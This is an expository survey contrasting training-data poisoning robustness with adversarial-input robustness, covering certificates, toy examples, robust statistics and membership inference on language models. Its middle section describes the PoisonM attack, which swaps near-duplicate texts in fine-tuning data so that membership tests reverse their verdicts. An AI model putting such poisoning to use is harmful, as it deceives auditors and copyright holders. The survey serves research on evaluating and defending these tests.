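# Robustness to Worst-Case Changes in the Training Data, and How It Differs from Robustness to Perturbed Inputs

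## Two definitions of robustness

A machine learning system is robust if its output stays reliable when the data it depends on change. A supervised system, which learns from labelled examples, depends on data at two points. A training procedure turns a set of examples into a model, and the model then maps each new input to an output, such as a class. An adversary can tamper with the data at either point to cause a wrong output. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a trained model get it wrong. *Data poisoning* is an attack that changes the examples before training.

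Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) report in *Abstract Gradient Training* that there are well-established methods for proving that a model withstands altered inputs, but far fewer for altered training data. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that the first kind of proof need not carry over to the second. Zhao's example is adversarial training, which fits a model to inputs under attack. It may make a classifier robust around each input and still miss a backdoor (a pattern planted in the training data that later triggers a chosen output). The two definitions already imply that one kind of robustness doesn't guarantee the other, and an example with six numbers on a line is enough to prove it.

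### One function with two arguments

The prediction is a function $F(D, x)$ of the training set $D$ and the test input $x$. The training set is a list of $n$ records, each usually an input with its label. Computing $F(D, x)$ means training on $D$ and then applying the resulting model to $x$, so for a fixed $D$, $F(D, \cdot)$ is an ordinary trained model. The *learner* is the map from $D$ to that model. It includes everything that happens in training, such as the choice of architecture, the loss and the number of passes over the data.

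$F$ is a function only if the same $D$ and $x$ always give the same output. This requires an extra assumption, because neural network training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the records. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, fix the initial weights and the order of the records, so their guarantees hold for one random seed. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, keep the randomness and distinguish two adversaries. The stronger one can tailor the altered data to the learner's random choices, while the learner makes new random choices after the weaker one has altered the data.

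**Test-input robustness.** Fix $D$. The prediction at $x$ is robust at radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$F(D, x') = F(D, x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The double bars denote a norm, a measure of the length of a vector. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so the allowed inputs around an image are those in which no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the allowed inputs fill a round ball.

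The ball is a modelling choice. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, replaces it with an arbitrary set $\mathcal{U}(x)$ of inputs that the adversary might submit in place of $x$, and treats the norm ball as one example. This extra freedom is useful because, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), norm-bounded shifts cannot model many of the realistic ways images vary. Still, the ball makes the adversary's power explicit, and most of the literature uses it.

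**Training-set robustness.** Fix $x$. The prediction is robust at budget $b$ if

$$F(D', x) = F(D, x) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } d_H(D, D') \le b.$$

The distance $d_H$ is the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions in which two equally long lists differ. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) uses this distance between training sets and writes the budget as a fraction $\eta$ of the $n$ records. The new records can contain anything.

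Hamming distance depends on the order of the records. If the last record in a list of distinct records is moved to the front, every position differs although the data are the same. Gao and colleagues therefore let their adversary reorder the list freely, and they count only the records that still differ under the best matching. A related measure that ignores order is the size of the *symmetric difference* of two training sets, which consists of the records found in exactly one of them, with repeats counted separately. Replacing a record removes an old one and adds a new one, so a budget of $b$ replacements corresponds to a symmetric difference of size at most $2b$.

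The largest $b$ for which the condition holds can differ from one test input to the next. In *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression*, Blum and Nguyen (2026) interpret it as a margin of safety for the prediction on that input. The counterpart for perturbed inputs is the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different output. In both cases, a proven lower bound on the margin is a *pointwise certificate*. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, since a better attack may exist.

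### Stable predictions and correct ones

Neither condition requires the prediction to be correct. A useless learner that outputs class 1 regardless of the training data and the input satisfies both at every radius and every budget. Hanneke and colleagues therefore split robustness to poisoning into ordinary accuracy and *prediction stability*, meaning that no change to the training data within the budget changes the prediction, whether or not it is correct.

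To join the parts again, one averages over test inputs and counts errors. On the input side, Montasser defines the robust risk of a model as the probability that a random test input, or anything in its set $\mathcal{U}(x)$, gets the wrong label. On the training side, Hanneke and colleagues define the adversarial risk of a learner as

$$\Pr_{D,\,(x,y)}\big[\, \exists D' : d_H(D, D') \le \eta n \ \text{ and } \ F(D', x) \ne y \,\big],$$

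where $y$ is the true label. The "there exists" sits inside the probability. The adversary learns the test input first and then picks the altered training set, so each test input can have a worst case of its own. This is *instance-targeted* poisoning, and it is a harder condition to meet than one in which a single altered training set has to serve against all test inputs.

Prediction stability is also harder to achieve than algorithmic stability, an older property that Hanneke and colleagues compare it with. Algorithmic stability requires only that the prediction will probably stay the same when one record, chosen in advance, is replaced by a fresh random draw from the same source. Under prediction stability, an adversary who has seen the test input can choose many records and change them to anything.

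Gao and colleagues found that learning remains possible when the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the number of records. A budget proportional to the number of records can in general defeat every learner, even when the task is only to find a separating plane through the origin. Hanneke and colleagues found that if some classifier in the chosen class makes no errors on clean data, the best achievable error is proportional to $\eta \cdot d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich the class is. The error per poisoned record is therefore higher for richer classes.

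Requiring exactly the same output is unrealistic for numerical predictions, so Blum and Nguyen compute a range. They consider every function in a class that fits all but at most $b$ of the records, and collect the values those functions take at the test point. In one example, there are three records with labels 10, −10 and 0, $b = 1$, and the functions have slopes that never exceed 1. The test point is at distance 1 from the records labelled 10 and −10, and at distance 10 from the record labelled 0. A function that fits 10 and 0 must take a value between 9 and 10 at the test point, and one that fits −10 and 0 must take a value between −10 and −9. No function fits both 10 and −10, because those records are at most 2 apart and their labels differ by 20. The possible predictions therefore form two separate intervals, so even the sign of the prediction is undetermined when one of the three records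 may be wrong.

The training data in that example may already be corrupt, as is usual when training a model. If the corruption replaced at most $b$ records, the clean data are also within $b$ replacements of the tampered data, because Hamming distance is symmetric. A certificate computed around the tampered set for up to $b$ replacements therefore covers the clean set too, so training on the clean data would have given the same prediction.

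### What separates them in practice

Test-input robustness concerns a fixed model whose input varies, whereas in training-set robustness the input is fixed and each training set $D'$ may produce a different model. Gao and colleagues therefore define their notions of risk and robustness for a learner rather than a fixed model, since the learner normally has to return a new model when the data change.

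The budgets have different units. The radius $\varepsilon$ is a distance, on the scale of the inputs, and means nothing until someone names a norm. The budget $b$ is a count, and a replacement record can lie as far from the original as the space of records allows. (Some threat models combine the two and let up to a certain number of records move a bounded distance each. A later section covers them.)

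Checking an altered training set also takes far more computation than checking an altered input, because it requires training the model again rather than running the finished model once. With 1,000 records and a budget of ten, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose which ten records change, even before counting the possible replacements. Nobody can certify a neural network by trying them all, so a certificate has to come from an argument about the learner that covers all the altered sets together.

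Finally, different people can make each kind of change. Altering a test input requires access to the input at the moment of use. Montasser mentions stickers on traffic signs that fool the vision system of a self-driving car. Altering training data requires access to a source of the data, possibly long before the model exists. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) point to Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts that end up in web-scraped training sets. Sometimes the same person could do either. A loan applicant, to take a case from Hanneke and colleagues, might get approval by corrupting the bank's training records or by slightly misstating a figure on the application form. The misstated figure affects one decision, while the corrupted records can also affect every later applicant.

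### A worked example

An example training set has six records on the number line. Class 0 has the inputs −3, −2 and −1, and class 1 has the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The model outputs class 1 for any input above a threshold and class 0 otherwise. The test input is 2.

One learner puts the threshold at the midpoint of the two class means. The means are −2 and 2, so the threshold is 0 and the test input gets class 1. Changing one record from 3 to 33, with its label unchanged, makes the class 1 values 1, 2 and 33, with a mean of 12. The threshold moves to $(-2 + 12)/2 = 5$, and the test input gets class 0. More generally, replacing 3 with $v$ puts the threshold at $(v - 3)/6$, so any $v$ of 15 or more flips the prediction.

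If the true rule is "class 1 above 0", then the new record, 33 with the label 1, is correct, and someone checking labels one by one would accept it.

A second learner uses the midpoint of the class medians. The medians are also −2 and 2, so on the original data it returns the same model, with a threshold of 0. Replacing 3 with 33 leaves the median of class 1 at 2. Replacing 1 with 33 instead gives 2, 3, 33, with a median of 3 and a threshold of 0.5. That is the highest threshold any single replacement can reach, even one that also switches the label, and it is well below 2. Replacing both 1 and 3 with 33 turns class 1 into 2, 33, 33. Its median is then 33, the threshold is 15.5, and the prediction flips. At this test input, then, the mean learner is robust at budget 0 and the median learner at budget 1. Zhao explains more generally that a single far-away point can dominate an average, while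 a few extreme outliers barely move a median.

The two learners have the same test-input robustness on the original data because it depends only on the model, and both produce a threshold of 0. In both cases, the prediction at 2 does not change under any shift smaller than 2. Examining only the finished model therefore cannot reveal which learner produced it or how many training records it would take to change its prediction.

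Robustness to changes in the training data also does not guarantee robustness to perturbed inputs. Suppose a learner ignores its data and always returns the threshold 1.99. It assigns the test input 2 to class 1, even if all six training records are replaced. But if the input moves down by 0.01, the learner assigns it to class 0.

Neither notion of robustness implies the other. With a radius of 1 and a budget of 1, the mean learner has only test-input robustness at 2, the fixed-threshold learner has only training-set robustness, and the median learner has both.

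The two kinds of change can still be related for particular learners. For the mean and median learners, only the gap between input and threshold matters, so moving the test input down by 1 has the same effect as moving all six training records up by 1. A budget of one or two records would not allow that change to the training set, because it alters every record.

### Replacing, inserting, deleting and relabelling

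So far every change has been a replacement. Gao and colleagues define separate adversaries for replacing records, adding them, removing them and flipping their labels. They also define one who may remove up to $b$ records and then add up to $b$. This adversary is essentially as powerful as the one who replaces records; the only difference is that the replacing adversary must keep the training set the same size.

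The type of change matters as much as the number of changes. For the example above, the table gives the smallest number of changes of each type that flips the prediction at 2, if every class must keep at least one record.

| Learner | Replace | Insert | Delete | Relabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of means | 1 | 1 | no number suffices | no number suffices |
| Midpoint of medians | 2 | 3 | no number suffices | no number suffices |

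Deleting and relabelling fail here because they cannot introduce new input values, so all the inputs stay between −3 and 3. Deletion can raise the threshold to at most 1, by leaving only −1 in class 0 and only 3 in class 1. Relabelling can raise it to at most 1.2 for the mean learner and 1 for the median learner. A single replacement defeats the mean learner, but an adversary who can only flip labels cannot change its prediction at this input. A claim that a learner is "robust to poisoning" therefore means little unless the kind of change is specified.

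The adversary needs more insertions than replacements to do the same damage to the median learner, because the old records still count toward the median. Adding two copies of 33 to class 1 gives 1, 2, 3, 33, 33, with a median of 3. Adding a third moves the median to 18 and the threshold to 8.

Insertion has also been studied separately, because adding correct data ought to be harmless. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026) calls a learner *insertion-stable* if its output depends only on which records are present and how often, not on their order, and if, when all labels are correct, adding records can only shrink the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. The mean learner meets only the first condition. If the true rule is again "class 1 above 0", the learner makes no errors when trained on the original six records. Adding 33 with its correct label raises the threshold to 3.875, so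 the model now gets every input between 0 and 3.875 wrong. The median learner also fails the second condition, but its threshold rises only to 0.25, because the same addition lifts the median of class 1 to 2.5.

If an adversary has already inserted or deleted training records, a certificate has to cover the reverse change. For example, if the adversary inserted $b$ records, the clean set is the current set with those records removed, so the certificate has to cover deletions. If the adversary deleted records, it has to cover insertions. This distinction does not arise for replacements, because reversing a replacement is also a replacement.

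### Three meanings of "neighbour"

The literature uses "neighbour" for three easily confused relations, which differ in what the distance is measured from.

A neighbour of the *target point* is a data point close to the one whose output is in question. The altered inputs in test-input robustness are neighbours in this sense. So are the texts near a target text that Mangaokar and colleagues let an adversary swap for one another when attacking tests of whether a model trained on that text. A neighbour of the *replaced record* is a substitute close to the record it replaces, regardless of where the test input is. *Neighbouring datasets* are two training sets that differ in one record. This usage comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what an algorithm's output reveals about any one record. Sosnin and colleagues call such datasets "adjacent" and define them by a Hamming distance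 of 1.

If "close" means within a distance of 1, the record 33 in the worked example is not a neighbour of the target point 2 or of the record 3 that it replaces. The training sets before and after the swap are still neighbouring datasets. If the adversary had replaced 3 with 2.5 instead, the new record would have been a neighbour of both 2 and 3, and the mean learner's threshold would have moved by less than a tenth.

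## Membership inference tests and records replaced by chosen neighbours

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) treated it as a privacy problem, in which someone who has a record tries to answer this question by querying the model. One of the paper's datasets contained hospital discharges, where merely appearing in the data is sensitive. With language models, the same question comes up in copyright lawsuits, when an author wants to show that a company trained on a book. It also comes up in audits, when a company has to show that it trained on data from a minority group.

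In each of these cases, someone may want the test to give the wrong answer. Mangaokar and colleagues study an adversary who changes training records to cause this. The adversary cares only about the test's answer for a text $x$, not about the model's ordinary behaviour. That answer depends on the training set $D$, just as a prediction $F(D, x)$ does.

### How the tests work

A language model assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The *loss* on a text is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so it is low when the model gives the text's tokens high probabilities. Because training lowers the loss on the training text, the simplest membership test classifies a text as a member of the training data when its loss is below a threshold.

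Some texts are easy for any model to predict, and other tests are meant to correct for this. The *reference* test compares the loss with that of a second model. The *zlib* test divides the loss by the size of the text after compression. *Min-K%* uses only the least likely tokens, and *perturbation* tests compare the text with slightly altered copies. Each test gives a text $x$ a score $T(x, \theta)$, where $\theta$ denotes the trained model's parameters, and classifies the text as a member if the score reaches a threshold $\gamma$. The usual measure of quality is the *AUC*, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect test.

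The tests do poorly on pre-training data, the large general corpus on which a language model first trains. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. With models of up to 12 billion parameters, no test had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub. They attribute this partly to the corpus being so large and the models training on it only about once.

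Having more copies of a text in the training data does not always make it easier to detect. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up how many exact copies of each test sentence a model's training corpus contained. On ordinary sentences from novels, the loss test had an AUC of 0.60 for a model with a billion parameters, and it did not improve between 1 copy and 1,000. The AUC was 0.83 on famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, but the test included only twelve such lines.

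### Near-duplicates and what counts as a member

A text can also be a non-member by the strict standard even though the model trained on much of its content. Duan and colleagues took Wikipedia passages that were not in the training data and found that, on average, 32.5% of their 7-grams (runs of seven consecutive words) appeared in it. For GitHub code the figure was 76.9%.

Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often label a non-member as a member if it resembles a member. They imagine an auditor who uses a test in court to show that a company trained a model on particular sensitive records. The company could defend itself by demonstrating the test's high error rate on similar records.

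Removing a text from the training data doesn't always stop a model from reproducing it either. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch and collected the training texts that a model could complete word for word from their openings. They deleted exact matches of those texts and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the texts, or about 1% when approximate matches were deleted too. Some of the surviving texts had near-duplicates in the data, while others were predictable, such as counting sequences.

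In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how large the problem can be for membership tests, even when nobody has tampered with the data. They took 200 news stories with naturally occurring near-duplicates and repeatedly fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B (trained the existing model further on a smaller dataset), with and without each story. They set the test's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate when neither the text nor any near-duplicate was in the training data. When the training data contained near-duplicates but not the text itself, the test wrongly called the text a member 99.70% of the time.

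Tests can also err in the opposite direction, by missing leaks. Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in texts from the pre-training data and found that tests confidently classed the edited versions as non-members. But a model that outputs a lightly edited version of a private medical record from its training data has still leaked the record.

Several researchers therefore proposed a looser definition, in which a text counts as a member if the training set contains any neighbour of it. "Neighbour" here means a neighbour of the target text $x$. Mangaokar and colleagues write the neighbourhood as

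$$\mathcal{N}_r(x) = \{x' : d(x, x') \le r\},$$

where $d$ is a distance between texts, and call $x$ a member of $D$ if at least one record of $D$ lies in $\mathcal{N}_r(x)$. A radius of 0 gives back the strict definition. They consider four kinds of neighbour: texts that share a run of seven tokens with the target, texts with a similar meaning according to an embedding model (which turns texts into vectors), texts within a certain edit distance, and exact copies only.

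With a suitable radius, most of the 99.70% false positives become correct answers, because the model did train on a neighbour of the text. Liu and colleagues found that the score detects this reliably, with an AUC of 0.98.

*Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) uses "neighbour" in another sense, for the altered copies of a text that its perturbation test creates as examples of non-members. Under the looser definition, those copies are members if the original is in the training data and they lie within the radius.

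### Swaps that leave the true answer unchanged

Mangaokar and colleagues asked whether tests become reliable under the looser definition. They assume an honest company that trains on text from the web, where outsiders can plant records. For example, a disgruntled novelist could plant text that lies outside the agreed neighbourhood of a novel but still makes the test label the novel a member, and then sue. Someone who wants to embarrass the company in a fairness audit could instead make the test miss data that the company used. The work first appeared in June 2025 and later in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference.

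A changed answer is only an error if the truth hasn't changed with it. If the adversary could replace any record with anything, they could simply remove every trace of the novel, and the test would be right to answer "non-member". The definition therefore restricts the swaps. For a budget $b$, the allowed training sets are

$$\mathcal{B}_b(D, S) = \{D' : |D'| = |D|,\ \ D' \setminus S = D \setminus S,\ \ |D' \,\Delta\, D| \le 2b\}.$$

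The adversary may remove and insert only texts in the set $S$. The training set keeps its size, and the bound of $2b$ on the symmetric difference allows at most $b$ swaps.

If $x$ is a member, $S$ is the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_r(x)$. The adversary can only replace neighbours of $x$ with other neighbours, so the number of neighbours in the training set doesn't change and $x$ is still a member. If $x$ is a non-member, $S$ contains everything outside the neighbourhood. No neighbour can enter, so $x$ remains a non-member. In both cases the new record has to be on the same side of the boundary as the one it replaces, but it can otherwise be completely different. (Threat models in which a replacement must stay close to its original come later.)

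A small norm ball around an image has the same purpose. If a picture shows a cat, changing each pixel slightly should leave a picture of a cat, so any other output from the classifier is a mistake. Mangaokar and colleagues also draw this comparison, with training sets in place of inputs.

The comparison is imperfect because a norm ball preserves the right answer only if its radius is small enough, which someone has to judge, whereas the restricted swaps preserve it by definition. The result is therefore only as meaningful as the definition of a neighbour. Under the seven-token rule, a long, unrelated document that happens to contain one short phrase from a novel makes the novel a member. A test that answers "non-member" in this case counts as fooled, but a judge might well give the same answer.

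### Robust sensitivity and robust specificity

A test's *sensitivity* is the probability that it recognises a member, and its *specificity* is the probability that it recognises a non-member. Mangaokar and colleagues define a robust version of each by letting the adversary choose the worst allowed training set before the model trains. If $L(D')$ denotes the parameters that result from training on $D'$, these are

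$$\text{RSens}_b = \Pr_{D}\Big[\min_{D' \in \mathcal{B}_b(D,\, \mathcal{N}_r(x))} T(x, L(D')) \ge \gamma \ \Big|\ x \text{ is a member of } D\Big],$$

$$\text{RSpec}_b = \Pr_{D}\Big[\max_{D' \in \mathcal{B}_b(D,\, \overline{\mathcal{N}}_r(x))} T(x, L(D')) < \gamma \ \Big|\ x \text{ is not a member of } D\Big].$$

The bar over $\mathcal{N}_r$ means everything outside $\mathcal{N}_r$. The adversary looks for the neighbours that lower a member's score the most, and for the non-neighbours that raise a non-member's score the most.

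Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a member has a score of 0.8 on the clean data. If the worst allowed swap lowers the score to 0.65, the test still identifies the member, and this training set counts towards robust sensitivity. If it lowers the score to 0.55, the training set doesn't count. Such a swap is instance-targeted poisoning with a restriction on the replacements.

### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

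The main theorem is about a test's *advantage*. At a given threshold, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for random guessing. Mangaokar and colleagues integrate this quantity over all thresholds $\gamma$. The average of a non-negative score equals the integral of the probability that the score exceeds $\gamma$, so the result is the average score of members minus the average score of non-members. This difference in averages is in the units of the score, so a value of 0.30 isn't a probability, and values can't be compared between tests that use different scales.

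If $A$ is this gap on clean data and $A_{\text{rob}}$ is the gap after the worst allowed swaps, the theorem is

$$A + A_{\text{rob}} \le \delta^*.$$

The expected *mapping error*, $\delta^*$, measures how closely a text on one side of the neighbourhood boundary can match a text on the other side in its effect on the score.

Suppose the average score is 0.80 for members and 0.50 for non-members, so the clean gap is 0.30. To hide a member, the adversary replaces the target's neighbours with other neighbours that affect the score almost as non-neighbours would. If this imitation is off by 0.02 on average, the members' average falls to 0.52 or lower. To make a non-member look like a member, the adversary replaces some non-neighbours with other non-neighbours that affect the score almost as neighbours would. If this imitation is off by 0.03 on average, the non-members' average rises to at least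 0.77. The attacked gap is then at most $0.52 - 0.77 = -0.25$, so non-members score higher than members on average. This matches the theorem's bound, since $\delta^* = 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05$ and $0.05 - 0.30 = -0.25$.

The theorem assumes that an adversary who wants to hide a member can replace all of the target's neighbours in the training set. To make a non-member look like a member, the adversary must be able to replace as many records as the target has neighbours in a typical training set that contains it. If a news story usually comes with 40 syndicated copies, the adversary needs 40 replacements in either case, and the theorem gives no bound for an adversary who can replace only one record.

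The proof also assumes that swapping the target's neighbours for random non-neighbours produces a training set that looks like any other without the target. This would be true if the records were drawn independently. But on the web, a popular novel comes with reviews and discussions, which would remain in the training set after the swap.

How much the theorem rules out depends on the mapping error $\delta^*$. An attack can't increase the gap, but if the clean gap is 0.30 and $\delta^*$ is 0.60 or more, the attack might have no effect. The attacked gap must be negative only if $\delta^*$ is below 0.30. Mangaokar and colleagues conclude that a test that does better on clean data is more vulnerable to poisoning. This follows if $\delta^*$ stays the same, but $\delta^*$ depends on the test and the learner, and could be larger for a better test. A learner could also limit how far a few records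 can move the score, for instance through differential privacy, but this would tend to reduce the clean gap too.

### The experiment

Mangaokar and colleagues built an attack called PoisonM to find out whether good imitations exist in practice. Broadly, the attack takes a text on one side of the neighbourhood boundary and edits it until it crosses to the other, while trying to preserve the original's influence on the test.

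They fine-tuned Pythia 6.9B for one pass over 100,000 background texts from Wikipedia, with 500 target texts planted among them. They held back another 500 texts as candidate non-members, but a held-back text still counted as a member if it had a neighbour in the training data. The targets came from AI4Privacy or AGNews, a set of news texts. The budget was 1 for each member and 10 for each non-member.

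The table gives the AUC of each test before and after the attack, with targets from AI4Privacy.

| What counts as a neighbour | Loss | Min-K% | zlib | Perturbation | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares a 7-gram | 0.587 → 0.252 | 0.561 → 0.408 | 0.564 → 0.375 | 0.600 → 0.274 | 0.647 → 0.089 |
| Exact copy only | 0.548 → 0.043 | 0.516 → 0.233 | 0.521 → 0.115 | 0.570 → 0.059 | 0.625 → 0.022 |
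| Similar embedding | 0.552 → 0.390 | 0.512 → 0.454 | 0.562 → 0.484 | 0.586 → 0.424 | 0.632 → 0.281 |
| Small edit distance | 0.572 → 0.430 | 0.542 → 0.502 | 0.539 → 0.470 | 0.590 → 0.447 | 0.642 → 0.337 |

The attack had the least effect on Min-K% under edit distance, where the AUC fell from 0.542 to 0.502. This was the only one of the 40 combinations, including those with AGNews, in which the AUC stayed above 0.5. The drops in the exact-copy row are the largest but also the least surprising, because a near-copy of the target counts as a non-neighbour under that definition. The adversary can therefore use the same near-duplicates that mislead the tests when they occur naturally.

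As the theorem suggests, the reference test was the best of the five on clean AI4Privacy data and the worst after the attack, under every definition of a neighbour. The pattern is weaker on AGNews. With embedding neighbours, the reference test was again the best on clean data, but three other tests had a lower AUC after the attack. These comparisons support the theorem only indirectly, because it is about average scores and not AUC.

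Model size made little difference above 6.9 billion parameters. Under the 7-gram definition, the reference test's score fell from 0.624 to 0.175 on Pythia 2.7B and from 0.645 to 0.089 on Pythia 12B.

Pooling evidence from many texts didn't protect against the attack. *Dataset inference* combines several tests to check whether a whole set of texts scores differently from known non-members. Its p-value should be low if the set was in the training data. With 7-gram neighbours, the p-value on clean data was 0.007 for members and 0.952 for non-members. After the attack, it was 0.999 for members and below 0.001 for non-members, so an auditor would have reached the wrong conclusion about both sets.

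Mangaokar and colleagues also varied the length of the shared run of tokens from 5 to 11. A shorter run lets more texts into the neighbourhood. This made it harder to pass off non-members as members, because the most convincing imitations counted as real neighbours. But it also made it easier to hide members, because texts with very little in common with the target counted too. Changing the size of the neighbourhood therefore reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Liu and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2025 that no single run length defines membership satisfactorily.

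### Weak tests, small models and one attack

The tests were weak even before any attack. Their clean AUCs in the table lie between 0.512 and 0.647, and at a false positive rate of 1%, the reference test identified only 10.8% of members under the 7-gram definition. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such tests can't serve as proof. An author who claims that a model was trained on their book would need to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for models that weren't. Outsiders can't measure this because they don't know exactly what is in the training set and can't afford to retrain a large model without the book.

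Still, an AUC of 0.089 is worse for an auditor than 0.5, because the test now usually ranks texts in the wrong order. An auditor who knew that every text had been attacked could reverse the answers and get an AUC of 0.911. But an adversary would probably attack only the texts they care about, and the auditor wouldn't know which.

Stronger tests also provide evidence that the underlying mismatch is real. Liu and colleagues (2026) cite the attack and distinguish it from their own result, which needs no adversary. Their main test, which requires training many comparison models, was almost perfect when no near-duplicates were present. They then removed near-duplicates above a similarity of 0.80 (measured by shared runs of five tokens) and retrained. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the test still classified absent texts as members 99% of the time when their remaining relatives had a similarity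 between 0.70 and 0.80. If 0.80 were the agreed boundary of the neighbourhood, these relatives would be non-neighbours that make the test give the wrong answer, like the ones PoisonM searches for. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the target produced only 10% false positives.

Whether the attack would work on pre-training data is unknown. Mangaokar and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, because of the cost, and cite other research in which poisoning during pre-training succeeded. But those attacks targeted the model's behaviour, and a membership test needs a measurable trace of individual texts. Nik Khah compared how two model families handled the same sentences, which had different numbers of copies in the two training corpora. The number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation in the difference in loss. If a real copy barely changes the score, ten imitations probably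 won't change it much either, and the test would be close to useless with or without the attack.

The budget of 10 also calls for some caution. If a planted text typically has only itself as a neighbour, the theorem's budgets would both be 1. Mangaokar and colleagues could hide a member with one swap but needed ten to make a non-member look like a member, which they list as a limitation. Needing more than one suggests that a planted non-neighbour is a poor substitute for a real neighbour. They also attacked all the targets in a single training set, so the swaps could total as many as 5,500, or about 5% of the records.

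The attacked AUCs are only upper bounds on what the tests would achieve against the strongest adversary, and treating them as bounds for the stated budgets assumes that swaps aimed at one target barely affect the others. The 0.502 for Min-K% therefore doesn't show that this test resists poisoning under edit distance. None of the five tests has a robustness certificate.

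## Differential privacy and robust statistics

The earliest proofs about replaced records predate adversarial examples by decades. Statisticians were asking in the 1960s how far an estimate can move when some of the data are wrong, and learning theorists took up the question in the 1980s. Work on adversarial examples in neural networks took off only after 2013. Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, was designed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, but it also limits what an adversary can achieve by replacing those records. In 2018, researchers found that the definition also works for altered test inputs.

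### Contaminated data

John Tukey and Peter Huber began the systematic study of robust estimation. In Huber's 1964 model, most of the sample comes from the distribution of interest, but a fraction $\eta$ comes from another distribution, which an adversary chooses without seeing the good records. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) concentrates on a stronger adversary, who looks at all $n$ records and then replaces any $\eta n$ of them with anything. This adversary has the Hamming-distance budget from the first section, with $b = \eta n$. The requirement on the output is weaker, though, because the estimate may change as long as it stays close to the true value.

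The sample mean fails this test for the same reason as the mean learner in the first section, and the median again does much better. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 and $\eta$ below a third, its error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \eta$$

with a probability of at least 95%. The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is the cost of contamination. With 10,000 records, 100 of them replaced, both terms are 0.01.

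The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest fraction of records whose replacement can move its estimate arbitrarily far. It is $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ records and about one half for the median. Replacing a smaller fraction can still move the estimate, and a small change can flip a prediction close to the threshold.

Robust estimation is harder in many dimensions. Tukey generalised the median to the "deepest" point of a dataset, chosen so that every half-space through it contains a large share of the records. The error due to contamination is still of the order of $\eta$, but computing this point is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. The geometric median, which minimises the total distance to the records, is easy to compute, but contamination can cause an error of the order of $\eta\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. If 1% of the records are bad and $d$ is 10,000,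 this error can be about 1 instead of 0.01. In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath and others found the first efficient estimator for which this error does not grow with the dimension.

### Malicious noise, nasty noise and stability

In the theory of learning that Leslie Valiant founded in the 1980s, a learner receives labelled examples from an unknown distribution and must find a classifier that rarely misclassifies new ones. Valiant introduced *malicious noise* in 1985. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a probability $\eta$ that an adversary supplies it instead, with any input and any label. The adversary cannot choose which examples it supplies. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that for practically any class of classifiers, no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is about 1% when $\eta$ is 1%.

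Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) gave the adversary more power in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*. Their adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. The number of replacements is still random, with mean $\eta n$. This doubles the limit to $2\eta$, and a learner with enough examples can get arbitrarily close to that limit for any class of finite VC dimension.

Under nasty noise, a richer hypothesis class does not raise the limit on error, because the adversary must use a single altered training set to cause errors across all test inputs. Hanneke and colleagues' limit for instance-targeted poisoning grows with the VC dimension, because that adversary can use every replacement to cause an error on one known test input.

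A learner has *uniform stability* $\beta$ if removing any one record from any training set changes the loss on any test example by at most $\beta$. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced this definition, which involves no adversary, in *Stability and Generalization* (2002) to explain why some learners do about as well on new data as on their training data. Replacing a record changes the loss by at most $2\beta$, because the old and new training sets become identical once the differing record is removed from each. So $k$ replacements change it by at most $2k\beta$. With $\beta = 0.001$, an adversary must replace at least 50 records to raise the loss on one test example by 0.1. For many learners that penalise large parameters, $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training records.

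### Differential privacy and group privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced, makes it hard to tell from a result whether any one person's record was in the data. This requires randomness. A randomised learner $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

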